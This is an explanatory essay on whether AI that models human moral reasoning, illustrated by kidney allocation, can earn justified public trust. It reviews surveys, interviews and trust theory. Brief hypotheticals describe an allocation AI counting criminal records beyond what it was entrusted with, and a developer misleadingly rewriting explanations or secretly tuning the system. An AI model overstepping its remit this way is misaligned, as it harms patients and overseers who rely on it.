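# Can AI that models human moral judgement earn public trust?

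## Moral decisions by AI, and what trusting them means

Some researchers build AI systems that copy how people make moral decisions, hoping that people who see the likeness will trust the systems' decisions. Kidney transplantation is one of their main test cases. There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need one, so somebody has to choose who gets one. In the United States, a national body called the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network designs the allocation policy and keeps the registry that matches kidneys to patients, and software already helps with the matching.

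### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney is available for two patients. Patient A has three dependents and has spent one year on the waiting list. Patient B has no dependents and has waited seven years. Their files are otherwise identical, listing the same weight, criminal record, years of life a transplant would add, and hours they could work afterwards. An AI system reads both files and recommends patient A. The two patients are a sample dilemma from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, an interview study by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025). Participants were told that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so seven years is a long wait.

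Parts of this decision are factual, such as how long each patient would live with the new kidney. Doctors can get that wrong, but they will eventually find out for the patient who receives it. Even with the best available facts, someone must still decide whether the three people who depend on patient A should count for more than patient B's six extra years of waiting. Doctors can't answer that with a blood test or a follow-up study. A normative decision is one like this, about what ought to be done, where the answer depends on values as well as facts.

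Normative decisions can't be checked against an agreed set of right answers. A developer whose program looks for skin cancer in photographs can grade it against biopsies, but the developer of the kidney system has nothing equivalent. Grading the system against the official allocation policy would show only whether it follows the policy, and people argue about the policy on the same moral grounds. A poll doesn't help much either, because people disagree. Of the twenty Americans whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 14 chose patient A in one further pair and 12 did in another. Even someone who thinks moral questions have right answers lacks a list of them that everyone else would accept.

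So developers take human judgement as the standard. A moral judgement model is a system trained or designed to reproduce the moral judgements of a person or group. There are two main kinds. One is a small model that researchers fit to people's choices, typically between pairs of patients like A and B. The other is a large language model, the general-purpose text system behind today's chatbots, which will give a verdict on the two patients if someone describes them. A small model can represent one person, or researchers can combine several people's judgements into one model for a group. Language models start out general, but Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention individual users who have tried to tune one to their own way of thinking.

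### What it means for an AI to decide as a person does

Suppose a physician follows a simple rule. She first asks whether each patient has any dependents, so a parent of one and a parent of three count equally. Some of the interviewees did treat dependents this way. If the patients are tied, she chooses the one who has waited longer. Under this rule, she gives the kidney to patient A.

Suppose a model gives each patient four points per dependent and one point per year on the list. Patient A gets 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 points and patient B gets 4 × 0 + 7 = 7. The model recommends patient A, so in this case it has decision similarity with the physician, meaning that it reaches the same verdict.

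If patient B has one child, the physician and the model no longer agree. The physician now sees two patients with dependents, so she turns to the waiting list and chooses patient B. The model gives patient B 4 + 7 = 11 points, still short of patient A's 13, and still chooses patient A. The model never had process similarity, which means reaching verdicts by weighing the same considerations in the same way as a person, so its first answer matched the physician's more or less by luck.

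More test cases would expose this model, but not every model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out that a neural network, a flexible model with many adjustable numbers, may learn a person's yes-or-no rule well enough to predict their choices but represent it as a roughly equivalent process that nobody can read. A high score at predicting the physician's choices is therefore good evidence of decision similarity but weak evidence of process similarity.

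Designers must also choose which version of the physician the system should resemble. Keswani and colleagues, in the position paper, want AI that reasons as its users would "given sufficient time and information", and they imagine a kidney system that decides as a physician would when calm and rested. Such a system might override the decision the same physician would actually make at four in the morning. Its reasoning would be closer to her own best understanding of how she reasons, but its verdicts would match hers less often. Its builders have to decide which of her choices express her values and which are slips, and that is partly a moral decision too.

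Perceived similarity is how far people believe that the AI decides as they do, whether or not it does. The physician sees only a recommendation and perhaps a line of explanation, such as "Patient A supports dependents." She could easily conclude, wrongly, that the scoring model decides as she does. If the hospital instead gave her an exact copy of her own rule as a page of code, she might find it alien.

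If likeness affects the physician's trust at all, it must do so through what she believes about the system. A company can abuse this by rewriting the system's explanations to make it seem more like her, without changing the system itself. Faithful explanations, which describe how the system actually reached its decision, guard against this. For the scoring model, that would mean telling the physician that each additional dependent adds four points, and she might well object. Researchers who want AI to reason as its users do and to report that reasoning truthfully call their aim cognitive alignment.

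### Trust, reliance and delegation

A standard definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do a particular thing that matters, and it holds whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. The physician could trust the kidney system but be unable to use it because her hospital hasn't bought it.

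On this definition, trusting someone takes more than being able to predict them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees know what this boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves. This matters for moral AI because a system that reasons as its user does should be easier for that user to predict, and a researcher could mistake this predictability for trust. A physician who can predict every recommendation a system makes may still be unwilling to rely on it when a patient's life is at stake.

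The definition fits AI awkwardly because Mayer and colleagues wrote it for a trusted party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, and a scoring formula is a poor candidate for that. The philosopher Annette Baier adds to the difficulty in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) by distinguishing trust from reliance. She observes that people can go on relying on the local shop for food after a poisoner has struck there, because they may have no other choice, but they no longer trust it. On her account, trust is reliance that depends on the other's good will, and she first defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She also uses betrayal as a test, since it is possible only where there was trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

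By Baier's test, the physician can rely on the kidney system but probably cannot trust it, because it has no good will that could fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots or institutions only where it shares important features with trust between people. But critics of the good-will condition, among whom the encyclopedia counts the philosopher Onora O'Neill, reply that people trust strangers without presuming any good will. People are also responsible for the kidney system. If its developer had secretly tuned it to favour patients with better insurance, the physician could rightly feel betrayed by the developer, though not by the system.

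Researchers can run most experiments on moral AI before philosophers settle this, because the experiments use trust in the thinner sense of willingness to be vulnerable to another's decisions. They usually measure it by asking people for ratings. When such an experiment finds that trust went up, it shows an increase in reported willingness, which may or may not be trust in Baier's sense.

Reliance is acting on an AI's advice, and it can happen without trust. In the position paper's kidney scenario, the hospital requires the physician to use AI, so she will rely on it whatever she thinks of it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill (2002) argues that when people have no choice, their actions are equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust.

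O'Neill is also critical of surveys about trust. People tell pollsters that they do not trust hospital consultants, yet are annoyed when their operations are delayed. On O'Neill's view, the better evidence is what people do when they have a real alternative, such as buying bottled water if they mistrust the tap water. For the kidney system, this would mean observing whether physicians follow it when they are free to ignore it, or whether patients ask for a human committee when they can. A questionnaire about a hypothetical AI provides much less direct evidence of trust.

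When a physician delegates a decision to an AI, she goes beyond taking its advice and lets it decide in her place. Baier's account of trust is useful here even for readers who reject her point about good will. She treats trusting as entrusting, in which one party gives another something valued to look after, with limited discretion over how to do it. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. Even if the babysitter means well, this is a failure of trustworthiness, because nobody entrusted the babysitter with the decor. An AI authorised to rank kidney patients by medical need and waiting time would fail in the same way if it started to count their criminal records, even if the physician happened to agree with the result.

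### Whether trust is deserved, and whose trust it is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The physician may have an attitude of trust toward the kidney system, and the system is trustworthy if it has the qualities that make that trust deserved. Either can exist without the other. The encyclopedia also distinguishes trust that is justified, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, meaning that its object really is trustworthy. If a careful audit clears the kidney system but misses a serious fault, a physician who trusts the system because of the audit has justified trust that is not well-grounded.

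Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that lead one person to find another trustworthy: ability, benevolence and integrity. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Similar moral reasoning is mainly evidence of integrity and shows little about the other two. A system that weighs dependents and waiting time as the physician does is following principles that she presumably accepts. It may still be poor at estimating how long patients will live, which is a failure of ability, and its maker may care only about sales, which is a lack of benevolence.

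O'Neill would put trustworthiness first. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the aim of simply having more trust and asks for "more trust in the trustworthy, but not in the untrustworthy". Her example of too much trust is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work written for Britain's national research assessment, people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters" to place trust well. In her lecture on auditing, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that badly placed trust is useful to those who make a business of duping others. If a hospital or company sets out to raise trust in its kidney system, that alone does not help patients.

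Researchers who study people's use of AI have a similar idea, which they call appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of it and notes that the field often confuses it with appropriate reliance. A common approach is to ask whether people's view of a system's performance matches its actual performance. That works for a cancer detector and for the factual parts of the kidney decision, such as survival estimates. But the choice between dependents and waiting time has no answer key, so there is no actual performance to match. This probably explains much of the appeal of similarity, since a physician who cannot check whether a moral verdict is correct can still ask whether the system reached it in a way she recognises.

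Unlike the physician, a public consists of many people, most of whom will never use the system and a few of whom will live or die depending on its decisions. Mayer and colleagues confined their model to one truster and one trusted party, and deliberately left aside trust as a wider social phenomenon, so their definition needs further work before it applies to a public. Similarity is even harder to apply. Researchers can fit a model to the physician's own judgements, but they can't fit a separate one to each citizen, because patients A and B are on the same list and need the same rule. Since people disagree about such cases, a system that reasons like one citizen will reason differently from some others.

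### The claim and its links

In the interview study, Keswani and colleagues write that modelling people's moral decision processes can help to build trust in AI's normative decisions, by showing that the system handles morally relevant factors much as humans do. In the position paper, Keswani and colleagues look forward to AI on which users are "both willing and justified to rely". Extended from users to a public, the claim is that an AI system will lead people to trust its normative decisions if it weighs the morally relevant features of a case as they do and truthfully shows them that it does. On this claim, their trust will be justified, and a whole public can share it.

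For the claim to be true, each of these has to hold:

1. People are wary of moral decisions by machines at least partly because they believe that machines do not think as they do.
2. Developers can build a system with process similarity, beyond mere agreement in its verdicts.
3. The system can show the likeness through faithful explanations.
4. People perceive the likeness when it is there.
5. Their trust rises because of it, and not merely because the AI gave the answer they wanted.
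6. The system deserves the trust it gains.
7. The trust reaches past the individual user to a public whose members disagree with one another.

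## The public worry that machines do not think as people do

Many people are wary of letting AI make moral decisions, partly because they believe machines do not think as people do. The evidence suggests that this is one reason among several, and probably not the largest. People also worry that AI will make mistakes, that it has no feelings, or that it has no standing to judge right and wrong. These worries need different remedies. For example, a kidney allocation system that reasons as its users do might reassure someone who fears an alien way of thinking, but not someone who objects that a machine cannot feel pity.

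### What the polls measure

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens, between 31 March and 2 April, how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 5% said a great deal, 18% a fair amount, 28% not much and 36% not at all. In July, YouGov reported that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. Adults under 30 were more trusting, but 69% of them did not trust it either. The two polls seem to have offered different sets of answers, so the lower share expressing trust in July is weak evidence that trust fell.

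In the spring poll, 32% of respondents had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make unbiased decisions, while 23% had that much trust in it to make ethical ones. So some people trust AI to be unbiased but not to make ethical decisions.

Inexperience with AI does not explain much of this worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a 2026 survey in which 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision on matters such as parole, loans or priority for a medical procedure. The medical example is close to the kidney case.

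None of these figures shows people's reasons. The 73% could include people who think AI weighs the wrong things, people who think it makes too many errors, and people who distrust the companies that sell it.

Other polls from 2026 are further from the question:

- In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trust AI little or not at all, but that was about AI in general.
- ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, found that 38% of adults in Great Britain see more risks than benefits in AI.
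- University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes nearer to morality, since 59.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But they were judging what people do with AI, and not how AI decides.
- Quinnipiac University (2026) found that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. They want a person in the room, which is different from wanting a machine that thinks like one.

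### What the kidney interviewees said about AI

People's reasons are clearer in conversation. Between January and July 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and at the end of each interview they asked whether AI could help medical professionals with these decisions. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, and 17 urged caution and recommended a good deal of human oversight, so at least ten held both views.

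One participant, P8, said of AI, "they don't think like a human. They don't think like me". P8's reason was that an AI might prioritise something P8 would not. Keswani and colleagues cite this complaint about process similarity, the only one they quote, in support of modelling people's decision processes.

P8 was also one of four participants who feared that AI would remove the human element from the decision, and one of two who feared a lack of empathy. But P8 saw a use for AI in filtering patients by criteria that people had set beforehand. P8 changed position during the interview on whether dependents should count, so it isn't obvious which position an AI would have to take to think as P8 does.

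Four interviewees were concerned about errors, and two about bias against marginalised groups. P10 was most scared by the thought of an AI without empathy. These numbers give only a rough idea of what matters to people, because the researchers recruited 20 members of the public to learn how differently people reason, not to measure how common each opinion is. The question was also open-ended, so someone who didn't mention the AI's thought process may still have cared about it.

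Some interviewees liked AI because they expected it to decide differently from people. Five hoped that it would be objective or impartial, and three that it would be free of human bias. P12, P14 and P16 worried about their own biases, such as valuing dependents because of their experience as parents, and imagined that an AI could be more objective. An AI that copied their reasoning exactly would also copy those biases. P3 wanted a computer to do "the cold math" so that nobody had to feel guilty about the result, and was willing to trust its answer if people had programmed it to weigh the criteria fairly. This condition concerns the AI's process, but it requires the process to be fair, not to resemble P3's own thinking.

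### A survey on human-like reasoning

Keswani and colleagues put the question more directly in a survey for their 2026 position paper. They recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded eight who had finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary kinds of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately tell people how it reached its decision.
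- Machine-Reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the participant's own.
- Human-Reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its designers meant its reasoning to "mirror how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

The researchers told participants to assume that all three kinds of AI were equally accurate. When asked whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI, 86.6% said yes. This is a very low bar, because a person could say yes on the basis of one scenario out of a thousand. The researchers did not ask a matching question about the other two kinds.

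The participants' choices across 16 specific uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud, and towards Process-Hidden AI for scheduling meetings and forecasting the weather. So the demand for human-like reasoning is strongest for normative decisions, as we would expect if the claim about trust is true.

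Participants then imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to harm in an unavoidable accident, and running a hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys when it was short of staff. More than 25% called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another 25% called it very desirable. Most called accuracy essential. More than half rated truthful explanations essential or very desirable, and more than half said the same about the AI correcting their own errors and biases. Many people apparently want an AI that decides as they would without those errors and biases.

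Survey participants also thought of their own low-stakes and high-stakes situations. They rated how much each of five qualities would make them more likely to trust an AI in those situations, from 0 (no impact) to 5 (very strong impact). Ratings for all five were higher when the stakes were high, but the rating for likeness rose the least.

| Quality of the AI | Average rise from low to high stakes | 95% confidence interval |
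|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear, easily understood explanation | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects for systematic errors or biases | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Lets the user adjust its decision strategy | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

People might already value likeness when little is at stake, so a small rise does not mean a low rating. The intervals for the last two rows also overlap a good deal, so likeness may not come last. Still, clear explanations gained about twice as much as likeness, which should have gained more if fear of an alien way of thinking were the main reason people were nervous about AI making life-and-death decisions.

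### How far to trust the survey

The descriptions favoured Human-Reasoning AI. Its reasoning resembles that of a "thoughtful, informed person", whereas Machine-Reasoning AI "can feel unfamiliar or foreign to human ways of thinking". Someone could choose the first because they want thoughtful, informed decisions, without caring whether the AI reasons like a human or a machine. An AI that fits the first description also need not think like the participant, since plenty of thoughtful, informed people would disagree with P8 about kidneys.

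A later ranking task fixed some of these problems. Participants ranked six systems that worked in different ways but matched the participant's own considered decisions equally well. The top choice was a human-reasoning system that was easy to understand and that the user could modify. The same system without the option to modify it came second, and a machine-reasoning system that was easy to understand and modifiable came third. On average, then, people preferred human-like reasoning over the ability to modify the system.

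This evidence is weaker than it looks because the wording of the options favoured human reasoning. The researchers described the human-reasoning systems as mirroring the way "you would want to make decisions", and the machine-reasoning ones as very different from it. Participants were close to choosing between a process they wanted and one they didn't, so their preference for the first is unsurprising.

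Participants' own explanations raise another doubt. When those who had said yes to the first question described their scenarios, many asked for an explanation but didn't mention wanting the AI to think like a person. One wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion," but Machine-Reasoning AI would also explain its process. Others wanted human-like reasoning for matters of empathy or romance, which suggests they hoped the AI would have some grasp of feelings. A few did ask for an AI that thinks as they do, including one who thought it would be more relatable because it might decide "similarly in ways that I do".

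Nobody in the survey used a working system, had to depend on one or saw one make a mistake. Participants predicted what would make them trust an AI, and people are often poor at such predictions. Keswani and colleagues call the survey a proof of concept and note that all its participants were in the United States. The survey is decent evidence that many Americans like the idea of an AI that reasons as they do, but weaker evidence that the lack of such reasoning is what worries them now. People can want a feature without distrusting AI because it lacks that feature.

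### Machines without feelings or moral standing

An older explanation is that people object to machines making moral decisions because machines lack minds. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies of this idea with online participants, before chatbots were in everyday use. It divided the mind into agency, the capacity to think, plan and act on one's intentions, and experience, the capacity to feel such things as pain, fear or compassion.

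In one study, participants read that either a supercomputer or a committee of experts and community representatives decided on parole. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the permissibility of this at 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for the computer. They also saw the computer as having less agency than the committee (2.73 against 3.88) and almost no experience (1.20 against 3.70). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference can be explained by an intermediate factor, linked the computer's lower ratings for agency and experience to its lower permissibility rating.

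In another study, participants found it less permissible for a computer than for a doctor to choose risky surgery for an injured child (2.71 against 3.43), even though the child recovered fully. Here, perceived agency helped to explain the gap, but perceived experience did not.

The worry that machines cannot think overlaps with P8's worry that they think differently, but a person can have one without the other. Bigman and Gray asked how far a machine could think things through, not whether it did so in the same way as the participant. A person could believe that a computer reasons extremely well but in a way no human would. Someone else could accept that it weighs dependents and waiting time exactly as they do, and still object that it has no idea what losing a parent is like. Showing them a faithful copy of their own rule would not answer that objection.

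Making the machine seem emotional did not help much either. When Bigman and Gray gave their medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants thought it somewhat more able to feel, but their permissibility ratings rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that an emotional machine also unsettles people, which may have cancelled out any gain.

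Better performance had a larger effect, at least when people could compare the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose the computer to make the decision. When the computer's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer. The effect disappeared when each participant judged only one of the two, so people seem to need the direct comparison. Still, the result shows that many people will set aside their objection to a machine if they can see that it performs better. The 2026 survey could not detect this because it held accuracy equal.

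These results are eight years old, and the machines in them were imaginary. Participants rated whether the parole computer could communicate with others, and people who talk to chatbots every day might well answer differently, so the low scores for agency may be out of date. Scores for feeling have probably changed less, since interviewees in 2024 still brought up empathy.

A recent military study found a related doubt about whether a machine has any authority on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a talking robot (41 cadets) or a human who did the same job (21 cadets). The cadets then faced an imaginary war and had to choose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The option with the fewest deaths overall, about 4 million, sacrificed all the civilians.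 Sacrificing all the soldiers instead would kill about 6 million people.

Each cadet made a choice alone, then chose again after receiving written advice to minimise total deaths. Nearly the same share changed their choice with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and most of those who had changed their choice changed it again. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the effects of robot and human advisers.

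The cadets' written reasons differed more than their choices. One wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness" and added, "He only sees the end goal." Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets with a human adviser could be just as rude, and one called the adviser an idiot, but none questioned whether the adviser could reason morally.

The remark about the end goal is a complaint about process, that the robot counts deaths and ignores everything else. The rest is about standing. Robot and human gave the same recommendations, so the content of the advice cannot explain why cadets doubted only the robot's capacity to judge. Those doubts also did not make the robot's advice noticeably less effective. In the terms used earlier, some cadets relied on the robot without trusting it. A researcher who looked only at their choices would have missed the worry.

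### The human decider as a black box

P8's complaint that an AI does not think like P8 is a reason to prefer a human committee only if the committee's members do. But P8 has no access to their thoughts either, and the interviews suggest that they would disagree with one another and with P8.

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. In one experiment, participants considered either a judge or an algorithm estimating the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Those who rated their understanding straight away, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Those who first had to explain the process in detail gave much lower and almost equal ratings, averaging 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. Trying to explain the process had shown them how little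 they knew about either. The same pattern appeared with recruiters and radiologists, though the gap narrowed less for recruiters.

The researchers attribute this to projection, in which people assume that another human decides roughly as they would and mistake this guess for knowledge. People do this less with algorithms, which seem less like them. To test this explanation, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people are good at judging a defendant's risk, and others that ordinary people are bad at it. The first group felt that they understood their own judgement better. They also felt that they understood the judge better, at 4.64 against 3.76, although they had learned nothing about judges. Their ratings of the algorithm did not change.

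In another experiment, participants wrote about how they differed from a radiologist before rating how well they understood the way a radiologist diagnoses a joint disease. Their average rating was 3.25, compared with 4.17 among people who had not done the writing. The same exercise about an algorithm made no significant difference, presumably because people had not been projecting much of their own thinking onto the algorithm.

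The same illusion appears in medicine. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*) found that people are reluctant to use medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand human providers' decisions.

An additional experiment in Bonezzi and colleagues' *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* gives a rough sense of how much perceived similarity matters to trust. Participants imagined that they had applied for a job and failed a screening based on a video interview. They rated their trust in the decision at 4.05 out of 7 if a recruiter had made it and 2.88 if an algorithm had. A third group first wrote about how they differed from a recruiter, and rated their trust in the recruiter's decision at 3.63.

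In a separate check, the same writing task closed about three-fifths of the gap in perceived similarity between recruiter and algorithm, but only about a third of the gap in trust. People still trusted an algorithm much less than a recruiter they had just described as unlike themselves. Feeling unlike the decision-maker therefore seems to reduce trust, but less than something else about algorithms does. The estimate is crude because screening job applicants is only partly a moral matter, and the similarity questions were about shared characteristics, not about weighing the same considerations.

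Projection also affects how much transparency people demand. In the supplementary experiments, participants wanted more of it from an algorithm than from a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist doing the same job. There are good reasons to ask a lot of algorithms, especially when one may decide thousands of cases. But if the kidney system must show that it thinks like P8, while people simply assume that the committee does, the system is held to a standard that the committee has never been tested against and would probably not meet.

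People can easily form the same illusion about machines. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A hospital might therefore calm some of the worry about its kidney system by adding a button marked "How this decision was made", whether or not the system reasons anything like a person.

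## The argument that similar moral reasoning earns trust

A kidney system that thinks like P8 would answer P8's complaint, but P8 might still not trust it. In the interview study, Keswani and colleagues spent little more than a sentence on the idea that likeness builds trust. In the position paper, Keswani and colleagues turned it into the case for a research programme. Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

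1. When a decision is normative and the stakes are high, many people will not hand it to an AI just because its verdicts are usually accurate.
2. People trust a decision-maker more when they believe that it weighs the morally relevant considerations as they do.
3. Developers can build an AI that weighs those considerations as its user would, given enough time and information.
4. The AI can report its reasoning truthfully, so that the user's belief in the likeness is true.
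5. Therefore, such an AI will gain its user's trust in normative decisions, and the user will be justified in trusting it.

Keswani and colleagues keep the results fixed in their examples, so that only the reasoning differs. They ask whether a literary editor would prefer an AI that applies her own standards or one that reaches similar judgements by methods she doesn't recognise. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may refuse to let an AI act for them unless it is like-minded. They accept that people might still prefer a dramatically more accurate system, and they don't claim that like-minded AI is always best when the stakes are high.

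These premises are not enough to show that the trust is justified. The physician could be right that a system reasons as she does, yet both could be reasoning badly. The argument must also show that similar reasoning is a good reason for trust, which depends on why the similarity matters to people.

### Why likeness might lead to trust

Familiar reasoning may be easier to follow, which would help the physician foresee a system's mistakes. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about some groups of people and usually wrong about others, users know when to trust it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

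Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that people interpret other minds by comparing them with their own, and that unfamiliar reasoning takes extra effort to follow. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether explanations based on familiar reasoning are easier to understand.

Similar moral reasoning could also be a sign of good intentions. The psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed the theory of salient value similarity, which holds that people trust those who seem to share the values they consider important in the situation. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students in Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which shared values lead to trust, and trust leads people to see more benefit and less risk in a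 technology. But someone who already trusts the nuclear industry may assume that it shares their values, and a survey can't easily rule that out. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, points out that most research in this field consists of surveys, which reveal little about causes.

Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, ran an experiment in which 152 students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and taking heroin, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's errors were typically about 5% of the true figure and the other's about 20%. The students also read that one adviser had agreed with them on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and that the other had given the opposite answers.

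Students trusted the more accurate adviser more, as measured by their ratings and how closely they followed the advice. They also put more trust in the adviser who shared their values, and this effect was separate from that of accuracy. An adviser's views on money have no obvious connection to the dangers of scuba diving, so the students probably took agreement as a sign of good motives. They also trusted advisers of their own sex and age group more, which is a warning that even superficial similarities can increase trust.

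Those advisers were human, whereas an AI may have no motives, though people can still read motives into it or into the company that made it. The usual questionnaire for value similarity, by Earle and Cvetkovich, also has people rate whether the other party "thinks like me" and "acts as I would". A high score could therefore reflect shared values, similar reasoning or similar decisions.

Jacovi and colleagues offer a third explanation, which they call intrinsic trust. People gain it when they understand how a model really reasons and that reasoning matches their expectations of how it should reason. The researchers compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient needn't understand the studies, only recognise that they are respectable and support what the doctor says. Extrinsic trust instead comes from outward evidence, such as a long record of correct diagnoses.

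An AI can earn intrinsic trust without copying its user. Some interviewees in the kidney study thought that being parents had biased them towards patients with dependents. If they expect a good decision-maker to avoid that bias, an AI that avoided it would match their expectations better than one that reasoned as they do. Someone with no idea how a task should be done has no expectations for an AI to match, so they can't gain intrinsic trust in it, however clearly it explains itself.

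Finally, people may care about the reasons behind a decision as well as the decision itself. A judge who reaches the correct verdict by tossing a coin has still wronged the defendant. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people whose moral integrity is at stake may want an AI acting for them to have what they regard as the right ethical reasons.

Moral reasoning does not have to match perfectly to earn trust, but some differences rule a delegate out. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Borders and colleagues on military medics, who decide which casualties to treat first. Medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who would accept more or less personal danger than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own group.

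These explanations predict different results:

| Why likeness would matter | What should raise trust | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar reasoning is easier to follow | Being able to forecast the AI's decisions and mistakes | Likeness, once the user can forecast an unfamiliar AI equally well |
| Shared values suggest good intentions | Learning that the AI puts the user's values first | The steps by which the AI applies those values |
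| The reasoning meets the user's expectations | Reasoning that the user considers correct | Copying habits that the user considers mistaken |
| A delegate should act for reasons the user accepts | Acceptable reasons, especially when the AI decides alone | A long record of matching verdicts reached for other reasons |

A good experiment would compare people's trust in a like-minded AI with their trust in an unfamiliar one that had matched their considered verdicts in a thousand cases. If they trusted both equally, similarity had probably mattered to them as evidence of how the AI would perform. If they still preferred the like-minded AI, they probably cared about its values or reasons too.

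Jacovi and colleagues propose a further test to determine whether trust is warranted. Researchers would measure people's trust in a model, make the model worse, and measure trust again. If trust didn't fall, it must have come from something other than the model's quality, such as a polished interface. A physician's trust in a kidney system whose moral reasoning resembles hers might fail this test, because the system's survival estimates could get worse while it went on counting dependents exactly as she does.

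### The case for judging AI by its performance

Many people would say that an AI needn't reason about morality as we do if it works. Korteling and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in AI should rest mainly on objective performance. People trust aeroplanes and mobile phones with almost no idea how they work, because others have tested them. Performance test results are also harder to fake than a reassuring explanation of how a system thinks.

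Korteling and colleagues also doubt that human reasoning is a good model to copy. People give too much weight to the first number they hear, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and favour their own group. Training does little to correct these biases. People also observe their own thinking poorly, so the reasons they give may be made up afterwards. Korteling and colleagues ask whether an honest black box might be more trustworthy than "a confabulating one", meaning a person who sincerely gives false reasons. The physician might be comparing the kidney system with a flattering but inaccurate account of her own reasoning.

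An AI that reasons differently can also catch mistakes that a copy would repeat. Suppose the physician misjudges which patient would live longer with the kidney in 10 of every 100 pairs. An exact copy of her would make the same ten mistakes and never disagree with her. A system with the same error rate but unrelated errors would, on average, correctly disagree with her on nine of those ten pairs. It would also raise about nine false alarms. A copy of the physician at her calmest would catch some slips she makes when tired, but not mistakes that come from her settled beliefs.

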